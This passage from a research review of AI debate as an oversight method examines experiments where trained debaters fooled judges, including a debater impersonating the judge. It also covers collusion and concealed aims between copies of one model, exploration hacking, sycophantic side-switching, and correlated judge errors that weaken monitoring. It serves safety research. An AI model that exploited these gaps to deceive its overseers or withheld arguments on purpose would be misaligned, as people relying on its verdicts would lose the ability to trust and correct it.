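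Flaws in the rules are another explanation, but they can't be the whole one. The critic earned reward only when the judge rejected a solution, gained nothing by being honest, and had the last word, but all three were also true of Bob in DeepMind's main experiment. Unlike the critic, Bob also had a tight word limit and a judge that reasoned carefully through each solution. When the DeepMind team removed the limit or weakened the judge, Bob behaved much like the other critic. The limit and the judge therefore seem the most likely reasons for the difference. But the two experiments also used different models, problems and training methods, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

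### Whether the critic has to improve too

Debate training is expensive and unstable partly because the solver and the critic learn at the same time. Training only the solver would be simpler.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a method called best-of-N to imitate some of the effects of training debaters to win, without training any models. The method draws several answers from a model and keeps the one the judge scores highest. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 replies to every critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker judge scored them all.

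The researchers could then calculate how any amount of selection would affect accuracy. If the judge ranks N solutions from worst to best, the chance that the best of n random draws is the one with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has an 18% chance of selection with ten draws and a 2% chance with one. The researchers used the same formula, with the ranking reversed, to pick the critiques that hurt a solution most. They could therefore strengthen the solver, the critic, or both.

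The experiment used 28 difficult questions from three sets, covering programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy on programming and proofs. Adding a critic countered this. Adding a reply raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Letting the solver think longer did not produce the same gains on programming and puzzles, so the critic's benefit there did not come only from the extra text. On proofs, longer thinking worked better than debate.

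Making the critic stronger had no significant effect on any of the three sets. An ordinary critic working from instructions did about as well as one selected to beat the solver. If this holds in general, it weakens the part of the case for debate that relies on two opponents pushing each other to improve.

The DeepMind team found the opposite in its preliminary runs. Training Alice against a fixed critic worked no better than training her without one, so the team considers it essential to train Bob as well. The results may differ because best-of-N selects answers separately for each question, so it cannot learn a trick that works on all of them, such as Alice's impersonation of the judge. A fixed critic might cope with the best of ten ordinary solutions but fail against a trick refined over thousands. When the DeepMind team cut the training problems to a fifth, Alice's gains in fooling the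 judge carried over to new problems better than the gains from training with an answer key did. The team thinks this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from question to question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

However, Arcadia Alignment does not claim to have settled the matter. Its margins of error were wide, and its questions may have been too easy for a better critic to make a difference. Its critics also had no private space to think, and they often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which would make a judge suspicious.

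The DeepMind experiments suggest that critics are worse at persuading the judge than at recognising wrong solutions. In one test, the team trained Bob, the critic, on the right verdicts and asked him only to say whether Alice was right. He learned to do this well. In another, his reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict, and he improved only slowly. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

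### Prover-estimator debate in practice

All of these experiments used simple forms of debate, not the protocols that come with proofs. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) is the first attempt to train models in prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true.

The experiments used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long stories. A larger commercial model stood in for the human judge at the end of each debate. The estimator learned from the correct verdicts on the subclaims, with a penalty of (y − p)² for each one, where p is its estimate and y is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. The prover was trained with reinforcement learning.

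Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% throughout training. The smallest prover behaved almost exactly as it had before training, and its average reward was usually negative. In a debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%, although it could read the story.

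Guan and Hou conclude that the right incentives do not guarantee that models can learn the right behaviour, which is a fair warning because the proof left that question open. They also argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but their evidence is weak. Their paper describes models that learned to exploit the estimator, but the prover barely changed, so it can't have learned to exploit anything. The models were probably too small to divide up a long story sensibly, and the 8-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. The estimator's training also differed from the theory, in which its reward is the negative of the prover's. Guan and Hou say that the results do not refute the protocol, and they did not test it against the obfuscated arguments it was designed to stop.

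### From mathematics to questions without an answer key

Like most debate experiments, these used questions with known answers. Without the answer key, the DeepMind team would have seen only Alice's reward, which looked best in the runs that were going wrong. Such experiments can therefore show that judge hacking happens, what it looks like, and which rules slow it down.

Experiments with checkable answers can also rule methods out. The DeepMind team tried showing the judge two of Alice's solutions side by side, and also tried making Alice write in short numbered steps. Both methods led to worse hacking than the ordinary one. If a method fails where a judge can check the arithmetic, there is little reason to expect it to work on questions of policy or research strategy.

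A success in mathematics is harder to generalize to other subjects. A judge who hears that an equation has only one real root can check this by working it out. When the objection is that a research plan is unpromising, the judge mostly has to compare how convincing the two sides sound, and the DeepMind team expects persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones there. Mathematics may be harder in one respect, though. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a flawed argument can still reach the right answer. So after Bob exposed a mistake, the judge might still have had to solve the whole problem itself. If it had only had to assess the argument, it could have stopped at the mistake.

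Choosing the rules is also difficult without an answer key. A developer could see that an unrestricted Bob was winning almost every debate, but not whether Bob was fooling the judge or Alice was getting most answers wrong. Nor could the developer tell whether a 150-word limit was keeping out bluster or real objections. Developers might be able to choose the limit on mathematics problems and then apply it to other subjects, but nobody has tested whether the same limit works best there.

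The DeepMind researchers suggest training with smaller models on questions without definite answers, and treating the verdicts of a more powerful AI judge, which takes no part in the training, as correct. This would reveal tricks that work only on the weaker judge, but other mistakes might fool both. Wang showed a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges. Some of these answers fooled the Llama judge too, although the models that wrote them had trained only against the Qwen judges.

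## How a debater's hidden bias could come to light

People use the word "bias" for several different things, and an opponent is much more likely to expose some of them than others. Suppose an AI debater argues that a hospital should choose scanner A over scanner B. The rules of the debate may have assigned it that side. It may sincerely but wrongly believe that scanner A is more accurate, perhaps because its training data contained many of the manufacturer's brochures. Or it may have a hidden aim, such as steering customers towards that manufacturer.

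### What the opponent knows and wants

The bias that comes from being assigned a side is hardly hidden, because the judge knows that each debater has to defend an answer. The opponent can usually see the same evidence and earns reward by showing where the case for scanner A is weak. Most debate experiments test only this kind of bias.

If the debater holds a mistaken belief, the opponent still has a reason to correct it in order to win, but can do so only if it recognizes the mistake. The premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie doesn't apply, because the debater isn't lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) that a debater who is convinced of a wrong answer could defend it as effectively as an opponent defends the right one.

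A concealed aim is even harder to expose. An opponent that does not share the aim has a motive to reveal it but may not know about it, because the opponent sees only what the debater writes, and all of that may be accurate. The opponent might notice that the debater never mentions scanner B's advantages, and mention them itself. This could correct the verdict without revealing why the debater left them out, and the hospital might keep trusting the same debater about its next purchase.

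### Two copies of one model

Debaters that are two copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves. They differ only in their instructions and in what they have read. The instructions can easily assign them opposite sides, but they will usually share beliefs and aims, which come mostly from training.

If both copies secretly favour the manufacturer, the opponent may be able to identify exactly what the debater is hiding, but its own bias gives it a reason not to point this out.

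Assigning sides may help expose a mistake that both copies of a model share. A copy that has to defend scanner B must look for evidence for that scanner, and may find test results that the model would otherwise have ignored. In the original version of debate, debaters choose their own answers, so both copies might choose scanner A and never discuss the evidence against it.

Some indirect evidence about copies comes from a different kind of debate, in which several models discuss a question to improve a joint answer. According to *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025), models with the same architecture or training data make correlated errors and can end up confirming each other's answers instead of criticizing them. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) used six benchmarks to test panels whose members were all built on the same model, and found that discussion mostly adjusted judgments the members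 had already made. The panels did better than a fixed reference on some tasks but not others.

A developer could instead choose an opponent from another model family. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) studied groups with one malicious member. Replacing an honest member from the same family with an honest one from a different family improved the results in every setting. But *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites research showing that a judge can favour the debater built on the same model as itself, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Mixing families may therefore help least with the most capable systems. Mixing also makes it harder to match the debaters in strength.

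### Arguing against one's own opinion

When two copies of a model share a false belief, one of them may have to defend a truth it doesn't believe. Carro and colleagues studied how well models do this in 2025.

The researchers collected 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. One is whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and treated each model's most common answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145.

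This procedure measures consistency, and the researchers describe it as a relatively weak test of belief. It could not reveal a hidden view, because a model might give the same insincere answer every time.

Next, the models read a judge description that clashed with their belief, then chose which side to defend. For example, a model that had put duty ahead of retribution might read that the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to prefer, but they rarely switched without a description of the judge. Claude and Gemini switched more often as consultants, who argue without an opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates.

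The models were trying to please a fictional judge, while the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective. Carro and colleagues interpret the switching as sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. It may also have been a sensible tactic, since the models had instructions to convince the judge. In either case, the side a debater chooses is poor evidence of what it believes.

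The models then debated each other on every question, with three turns each and about 200 words per turn. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended what they believed, and consultants were also more persuasive when they did. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the premise that lying is harder. If they are right, a mistake that both debaters share is especially damaging, because the debater assigned to the truth would be the less persuasive one.

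However, the advantage may have come from the judge's opinions. When different models debated the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time on average, whichever model defended it. Almost any current model would give the same answer to some of the questions, such as whether a personal trainer should claim to have more certifications than they do. If the judge shared the debaters' views on these questions, a debater arguing for its own belief was also arguing for the judge's, and could win without arguing any better.

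Carro and colleagues also think the judge's beliefs played a substantial role, and they suggested measuring those beliefs in future work. They did this with human judges in their 2026 study, but on questions of fact.

The quality ratings strengthen this doubt. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that one model had written for opposite sides of the same question, without knowing which side the model believed. It tended to rate the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. It also rated these arguments as slightly more aggressive. So by these measures, the models argued better for the side they didn't believe, even though they were less likely to win with it.

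Carro and colleagues suggest this might be because lying takes effort and leads people to tell longer, more elaborate stories, but are unsure whether the same is true of AI. A simpler explanation is that a debater arguing the less popular side has to provide more evidence because it can't rely on the judge's agreement. Either way, a well-made argument doesn't show that a debater is sincere, and Liu and colleagues found that people are also poor at noticing manipulative style.

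Speaking order was a separate source of bias. When debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the 290 debates for five of the six pairs of models. The second speaker could immediately answer the first speaker's latest argument and had the last word. Simultaneous speeches remove this advantage. Irving and colleagues also suggested offsetting it with extra points, as Go does by giving the second player 6.5 points, but the judge would then have to score the debate instead of only naming a winner.

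### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and colleagues developed cross-examination because dishonest debaters kept changing what their words meant. In one of their examples, Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says three of them are no greater than 5 and two are "between 5 and 10".

If "between" includes 5, both of Alice's counts are correct, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, she has counted nothing twice, but her second count is wrong because 7 is the only prime in that range. She can therefore switch meanings to suit the objection, saying that "between" excludes 5 if Bob says she counted it twice, and that it includes 5 if he disputes the second count.

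Cross-examination prevents this as follows:

1. Alice makes her argument, and the system saves a copy of her as she was at that moment.
2. Bob asks the copy what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of the symbols <, > and =.
3. The copy answers without seeing anything that happened later, so it can't choose the meaning that best answers Bob's objection.
4. Bob chooses his objection based on the answer. If the copy says "greater than 5 and at most 10", he attacks the second count. If it says that 5 is included, he points out the double counting.
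5. If Alice later uses the other meaning, Bob shows the judge her copy's answer.

Bob can also ask several fresh copies the same question and show the judge any contradictions between their answers. This questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge only has to read the answers a debater cites.

In this example, Bob could simply have asked Alice what she meant before objecting. Cross-examination is more useful when there isn't enough room in the debate to define every term. In the team's debates about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air, and it could mean the volume under water or the displacement caused by the weight. Either difference could decide whether a claim was true.

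In theory, cross-examination also lets a judge settle harder problems. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge can go beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Alice can't show the judge such a solution in full, but her copies have to answer questions about any detail of it without knowing why Bob is asking, so she effectively has to commit to all of it in advance.

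With AI debaters, the system can reload a saved state. For people, Barnes and colleagues proposed teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room. If a statement is disputed, the debater's absent partner reads the debate only up to that statement and says what it meant. The challenger's partner then sees this answer alongside the debater's own and tries to pick out the absent partner's. If the debater's answer has shifted to suit the later debate, the challenger's partner should do better than chance. Barnes and colleagues had not yet tested this version.

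Cross-examination exposes inconsistency, which is only sometimes a sign of bias. A debater that sincerely believes scanner A is more accurate will say so every time, and so will one that secretly favours scanner A's manufacturer, if it has a consistent story. Bob might find out that the biased debater's definition of "accurate" suits scanner A, but not why it chose that definition.

The method also works best when the debaters are copies of each other, which is when they are most likely to share a bias. The theoretical argument assumes that copies can predict each other's answers, which Bob must do to know which questions will expose a contradiction. An opponent from another model family may share fewer of Alice's blind spots, but will probably be worse at predicting what her copies will say.

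An honest debater can look inconsistent too. Barnes and colleagues let debaters ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If an honest copy of a debater gives a misleading answer 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that it will do so at least once in ten attempts. A commenter on their post, discussing a variant of the team version, warned that a debater might ask something so obscure that even honest teammates would disagree.

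The researchers also worried that a debater could evade questions by saying that they are badly framed, although it would then find it hard to use the disputed claim in its own argument. They suspected, too, that the game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides use, at least one side would gain by changing its own. Each debater has to give the same answers as its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but cannot coordinate in secret. Training might therefore be unstable.

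Some later theory uses "cross-examination" for a different procedure. In Holland and colleagues' version, the cross-examiner accepts or challenges each claim in turn, and the judge settles the first challenged claim. This can catch a false step, but it doesn't involve questioning an earlier copy of a debater.

### Looking inside the opponent

Inspecting a debater's internal workings might reveal what its answers do not. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested a simple version in which each debater would receive the other's activations from earlier turns. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They expected this to make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". The opponent would detect the lie but would still have to convince the judge.

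A 2020 proposal adds transparency tools, which help people or AI systems interpret what happens inside a model. Alice and Bob are again copies of one model and can cross-examine each other. They can also inspect each other's internals, including saved versions from earlier in the debate, and win by showing the judge evidence of deception or other dangerous behaviour. If Bob found that Alice recommended scanner A because of a hidden preference for its manufacturer, he could win by revealing it.

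The proposal assumes that such tools can find this kind of evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, suggests that they cannot yet. AI agents can already use interpretability tools to examine other models, and according to the review, a capable enough agent with varied tools should be hard to deceive. But the review reports that current tools for reading a model's internals, such as activation oracles (which answer questions about activations in words), give these agents no clear advantage.

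The debaters would also have to learn to use the tools, discover that using them wins debates, and know what to look for. The obvious way to teach them is with examples of deceptive models, which developers want to avoid producing.

Arguing an assigned side can also look like deception. A debater who has to defend an answer it considers wrong is making arguments it doesn't believe, and a good tool might detect this even if the debater is harmless. Bob would have to show that Alice had a dangerous aim of her own and was not just following the rules. One suggestion is to require debaters to care only about the current debate, so that any longer-term aim counts as a violation, but this might be difficult to enforce.

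The judge also has to understand the evidence. Software could confirm that a reading came from Alice's internals, as it confirmed quotations in the story experiments, but not that Bob had interpreted the reading correctly. A dishonest Bob could misrepresent a harmless reading. Inspection also wouldn't help much if both debaters made the same mistake, since Bob would find only that Alice sincerely believed the same thing he did.

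### Arguments that neither side makes

Good tools help only if someone uses them, and two debaters with the same concealed aim might both avoid certain arguments, such as those that mention a known fault in scanner A. The judge would read an ordinary debate with objections and replies, and could not tell that something was missing. This is the collusion objection to debate. The debaters would not need to communicate, because two copies of the same model could make the same choice independently.

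The main protection against collusion is that one side's gain is the other's loss, so a debater who keeps quiet about a flaw in the other's argument gives up a chance of winning. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on. The debaters could tell consistent lies and both collect the reward.

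However, training can reward an argument only after a debater has made it. If Bob never mentions the fault, training can't reinforce the argument, even if it would have won many debates. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model deliberately avoids a successful strategy to stop training from reinforcing it.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* proposes an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters are not missing out on much reward by leaving strategies untried. If Bob could win more often by mentioning the fault, he is missing out on reward. So if a developer could show that no untried strategy would do much better, Bob could not be withholding an argument that would often have won. The developer would not have to define scheming or read Bob's intentions.

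Buhl and colleagues list several ways to check whether debaters are neglecting better strategies. A developer could train a model to predict how much reward the debaters would gain by exploring further, or draw many arguments from a trusted model and see whether the best of them do better than the debaters' own. The developer could also keep training one debater, Bob, while leaving the other, Alice, unchanged. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she had not been neglecting better strategies.

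Any of these methods could miss something. A trusted model may overlook the same things as the debaters, and further training will not help if Bob still never mentions the fault. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to obtain a robust guarantee, and call this a major gap in their argument. They expect a guarantee to require new methods for examining models' internals. Early experiments by Brown, Kirch and colleagues in 2026, using small models, suggest that exploration hacking may be a more serious problem in debate than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

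In principle, an exploration guarantee could also help with shared mistakes. If neither debater believes that scanner A is faulty but the evidence would convince the judge, leaving out that argument is still a missed chance to win. But the guarantee measures missed reward, which depends on the judge's verdicts rather than the truth. If the judge would wrongly dismiss the evidence, the debaters lose no reward by leaving it out. More exploration could also help them find arguments that exploit the judge's mistakes.

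## Independent checks on claims and verdicts

Cross-examination and tools for inspecting a model's internals give the judge more evidence, but the judge may still misread it. Independent checks don't rely on the judge's reading of the evidence. Some test a single claim in a debate, for example by checking whether a quotation is genuine. Others test the verdict, for example by asking experts to work through the question again.

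### What a check on one claim certifies

Software can check a quotation by searching for it in the source. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, it marked quotations as verified if they exactly matched text in the story and as unverified if they didn't. Michael and colleagues let debaters use up to 250 of the 750 characters in each turn for certified quotations, which the judge's screen listed in the order they appear in the story. The judge could therefore check a passage's position as well as its wording. In the debate about "The Cool War", this let the judge confirm that the scene B kept quoting came before the frame-up.

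These quotations were more useful than the debaters' commentary on them. Khan and colleagues ran versions in which debaters could only quote, could only argue, or could do both. GPT-4 Turbo judged most accurately when it saw only quotations. It judged least accurately when it saw only arguments, because debaters defending wrong answers could then lie more easily.

A genuine quotation can still mislead. Pashkov's line about favouring disturbances near the United States was in the story, but it moved the judge to 70% confidence in the wrong answer. Software also can't supply a passage that nobody quotes. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the honest debater had chosen quotations poorly in 67% of them. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. AI judges also sometimes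 believed unverified quotations, despite instructions not to. A developer could prevent this by deleting those quotations before the judge sees them.

If running a program produces a wrong output, the claim that it works is false, but a correct output for one input doesn't show that the program works for others. The faulty tree-building program, for example, passed the tests supplied with its problem. The test also has to be correct, and many of the BigCodeBench tasks had flaws.

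A proof checker such as Lean can confirm a claim about infinitely many cases because it checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. It therefore rejects an obfuscated argument even if only one of its 100 steps is false. But someone first has to write the argument in the checker's formal language, which may be impossible for a physicist's hunch or a judgment about policy.

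The formal statement may also differ from what people think it means. For example, Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a theorem about a formula that most mathematicians would call undefined may hold for a reason nobody intended. Lean also can't check whether a theorem's assumptions hold in practice. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues used it to check their theorem about doubly-efficient debate, they confirmed that the conclusion followed from the assumptions, but not that real debaters and judges would satisfy them.

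### When a few checks make the verdict worse

An experiment in 2026 found that checking a few claims can make verdicts less accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a state called the Ossene Compact compared with its rival. Two copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They held three debates on each question, or 318 in total.

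The judge saw only the transcript. It was either another copy of the same model or a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The judge could ask a checker a limited number of questions. The checker was a further copy of the larger model, with access to the description, and it replied that a statement was supported, contradicted or not addressed. The table shows how often the judge sided with the dishonest debater.

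| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

The last row comes from only 39 debates, which is too few to show that 20 checks were better than none.

The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had got right without checks but wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the checker had called a true, or nearly true, statement by the honest debater false. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a group called the Directorate had paid a penalty in iron without dispute. The text said that the Directorate had paid, but didn't say whether anyone disputed the penalty. The checker replied "no" when it should have replied "not addressed".

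In about 80% of its cases, the smaller judge made a different mistake. It asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and took the confirmation as a reason to believe that side.

Both mistakes come from giving a check too much weight. Suppose a judge is 98% sure that Alice is honest and checks one of her claims. If she is honest, the claim is true, and the checker has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If she is dishonest, the chance of a rejection is 50%. A rejection is ten times as likely if Alice is dishonest, so it should lower the judge's confidence in her from 98% to about 83%. The judge should still rule for her, because treating the rejection as decisive would overturn a verdict that is probably right.

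Several features of the experiment made this kind of harm likely. Without checks, the larger judge was wrong in only 1.9% of debates, so there were far more right verdicts to spoil than wrong ones to correct. The checker made mistakes, and the debaters had no chance to respond to them. The judge also chose which claims to check, and often picked ones that didn't settle the question. The story experiments avoided most of these problems because software looked for an exact match for every quotation. In the halving example, a single look-up was enough because Alice's earlier answers made her total depend on that one number. A few checks should therefore help if they are accurate and test claims that the debater's case depends on. The opponent is probably better than the judge at picking such claims.

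The larger judge did surprisingly well without checks, since it knew nothing about these worlds. The dishonest debaters may have argued badly, or the wrong answers may have been easy to recognise from their wording. The smaller judge had more room to improve and still got worse, though its rise from 18.6% to 21.4% with one check could be chance. With more skilful liars, even a few imperfect checks might do more good than harm.

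### Disagreement that disappears on a second look

If several judges vote on each question, a developer who lacks the resources to check every verdict can start with the close votes. However, Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, found that most disagreement disappears once the judges see each other's verdicts.

Seven AI judges, each from a different company, decided whether each of 600 short programs was correct. A full set of tests provided the ground truth. The judges first voted independently. In three further rounds, each judge saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and voted again. Shu calls this debate, although the judges discussed the program among themselves instead of listening to two debaters.

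Shu followed the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable answer in every round. The judges were unanimous on 39.5% of these at first and on 95.2% after one round of discussion, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, 16 of them by a split vote. After three rounds, it was wrong about 22, all by unanimous vote.

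Shu then replaced one judge's vote with a vote based on running each program on a fixed fifth of its tests. This vote was "correct" if the program passed them all. Replacing each of the seven judges in turn gave 291 × 7 = 2,037 trials per round. Before the discussion, the new vote changed the majority from wrong to right in 8 trials, which involved only two programs. After one, two or three rounds of discussion, it never changed the majority.

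Replacing one vote out of seven can change the result only if the vote was 4 to 3. Ten programs had a 4-to-3 vote before the discussion, two after the first round, and none after that.

The voting rule also underuses the test results. A program that fails any of these tests is certainly wrong, because the tests belong to the full set that defines the right answer, but the rule gives a failure no more weight than one judge's opinion.

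Shu also let the check overrule the panel. When it did so only on close votes before the discussion, it corrected the verdicts on two programs and made no mistakes. When it could overrule any verdict after the discussion, only a third of the changes were right, and accuracy fell by 0.34 percentage points, or one program in 291. The wrong changes must all have come from programs that passed the small set of tests but failed the full one. A better rule might let a failed test overrule the judges but treat a pass as weak evidence.

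The judges' arguments explain little of the lost disagreement. Shu repeated the second vote under different conditions and compared the results on 280 programs.

| What the judges saw before voting | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|
| First vote: only the program | 43.2% |
| Second vote: a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
| Second vote: six made-up verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Second vote: the six real verdicts without reasons | about 90% |
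| Second vote: the six real verdicts with reasons | about 94% |

Asking the judges to look again produced most of the agreement by itself. Seeing other verdicts mainly affected which way the judges moved. When they changed their votes, 96.3% of the changes were towards the majority they had seen if the verdicts were real, and 89.5% if the verdicts were made up. So a developer who wants to use disagreement as a guide should keep the judges' first independent votes and run any checks before asking them to look again.

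It is less clear how useful the lost disagreement was. Two-thirds of the wrong majority verdicts among the 291 programs came from split votes, but 60% of all votes were split. Split votes were wrong about 9% of the time and unanimous votes 7% of the time, so a split vote was at most a weak sign of error.

The closeness of the vote was a better guide to whether the verdict was right. Across all 600 programs, the majority was right in 65.3% of 4–3 votes and 85.5% of the rest. The 291 programs included few close votes because Shu dropped every program for which any judge gave an unreadable answer, and those were mostly contested programs. One judge was involved in 256 of the first 277 programs dropped, but the results were similar without that judge.

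### Reversing the order and repeating the judgment

An easy way to test a verdict is to reverse the order of the two sides, as Kovařík and Carey proposed. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked AI judges which of two answers was better, then swapped their positions and asked again. The smallest judge, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, changed 32% of its verdicts. Four versions of MiniMax, a much better judge, each changed between 11.7% and 14.7% of theirs.

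If a verdict changes with the order, the judge must be wrong in one of the two cases, so the developer can set that verdict aside or send it to someone else. Khan and colleagues' GPT-4 Turbo judge was sometimes more than 98% confident even when swapping the sides reversed its verdict, so confidence alone would not always reveal the problem. The test misses verdicts that are wrong in both orders, as in the bridge example.

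Rearranging the transcript works only if the debaters spoke simultaneously. If they took turns, the later speeches respond to the earlier ones, so the developer has to run a new debate. *More Debate, Same Evidence* describes a similar test in which a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 discussed whether some evidence supported a claim, using all six possible speaking orders. The panel's accuracy on scientific claims was 8 percentage points higher in the best order than in the worst. On the other five sets of questions, the difference was 1.6 to 4 points.

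Repeating a judgment can correct random mistakes. Khan and colleagues found that a majority of three GPT-4 Turbo verdicts on the same debate was 4 percentage points more accurate than one verdict. Taking more than three votes added nothing, and in consultancies voting lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point. Yang and colleagues found even less benefit on a set of questions designed to mislead judges. Their smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

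Repeated votes add so little because a model tends to make the same mistake each time. Yang and colleagues describe this statistically, giving each question its own probability that the judge will answer it wrongly. If that probability is close to zero for most questions and close to one for a few, asking again makes little difference.

Under the same model, correlated errors could make the repeated checks in Buhl and colleagues' safety case much less reliable. Five checks that each miss a flaw 10% of the time would all miss it once in 100,000 times if their errors were independent. With an error correlation of 0.68, which is within the range Yang and colleagues measured for MiniMax, all five would miss it about once in 21 times.

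Holding a new debate may help more than judging the old one again, because the honest debater gets another chance to find the decisive evidence. This could correct some of the failures that Khan and colleagues attributed to poorly chosen quotations. A new debate is less likely to help when the debaters misunderstood the evidence, since the same models will probably do so again.

### How many votes a panel is worth

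Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. A formula from survey statistics measures how much a panel loses when its members' errors are correlated:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The value of r is 0 when one judge's error gives no information about another's, and 1 when the judges always err together. To derive the formula, suppose each vote has variance v. The average of N independent votes then has variance v/N, and the average of n correlated votes has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the number of independent votes that would be as reliable as the panel.

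Yang and colleagues measured r by drawing several votes from the same model. It was between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax, and between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3. With an r of 0.68, seven judges count as 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.68) = 7 / 5.08, or about 1.4 votes. With an r of 0.95, they count as 7 / 6.7, or about 1.04 votes, so the other six judges add almost nothing. A panel of any size counts as at most 1/r votes, which is about 1.5 in the first case and 1.05 in the second.

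Giving copies of one model different roles may not help much. The three GPT-5.5 agents in *More Debate, Same Evidence* acted as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert. Their errors had a correlation of 0.52 between the sceptic and the advocate, 0.65 between the sceptic and the expert, and 0.86 between the advocate and the expert. The average correlation was about 0.67, so the three agents were worth about 1.3 independent votes.

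The sceptic was more independent on some sets of questions, but any two agents that agreed could outvote it. The second-round arguments were also mostly very similar to those in the first round. Rewriting the agents' instructions didn't solve the problem either. The panel got 49 of the 120 test questions wrong under all eight sets of instructions.

Models from different companies are more independent, but less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

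The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge, at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

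Several obvious remedies failed:

- Two models from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than two from different companies. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- Having the models reason before they answered raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.
- Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely improved on a simple majority, even though Kohli used the right answers to set the weights.

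Some of the errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. When Kohli had the models choose the better of two responses instead, the panel was worth 2.0 votes.

Kohli estimates that comparable panels of people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. This is probably too high, since the people's own majority defined the right answer. Kohli also drew each pair's labels at random from the whole pool, which mixes together the consistent biases of different people. In Carro and colleagues' human panels, voting added only a few points to accuracy. Diverse juries may still be harder to fool, as the theory suggests, but a jury's mix of companies is weak evidence that its members have different blind spots.

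Developers can measure r directly only on questions with known answers, because they have to know when each judge is wrong. Judges whose errors look fairly independent on those questions might still share a mistaken belief about the subject of a real debate, in which case they could all be wrong together despite the low measured correlation.

### Auditing a random sample

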